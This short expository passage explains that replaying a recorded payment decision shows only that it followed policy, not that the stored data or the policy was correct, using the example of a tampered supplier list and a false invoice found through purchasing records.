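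A matching verdict does not show that the stored facts were true. If a thief had altered the firm's supplier list before the payment, the replay would use the same altered list and return "permit".

Replay can therefore show that a decision followed its policy, but not that the policy was sensible or the payment was right. The manager had to check the firm's purchasing records to learn that the goods on the false invoice never existed.
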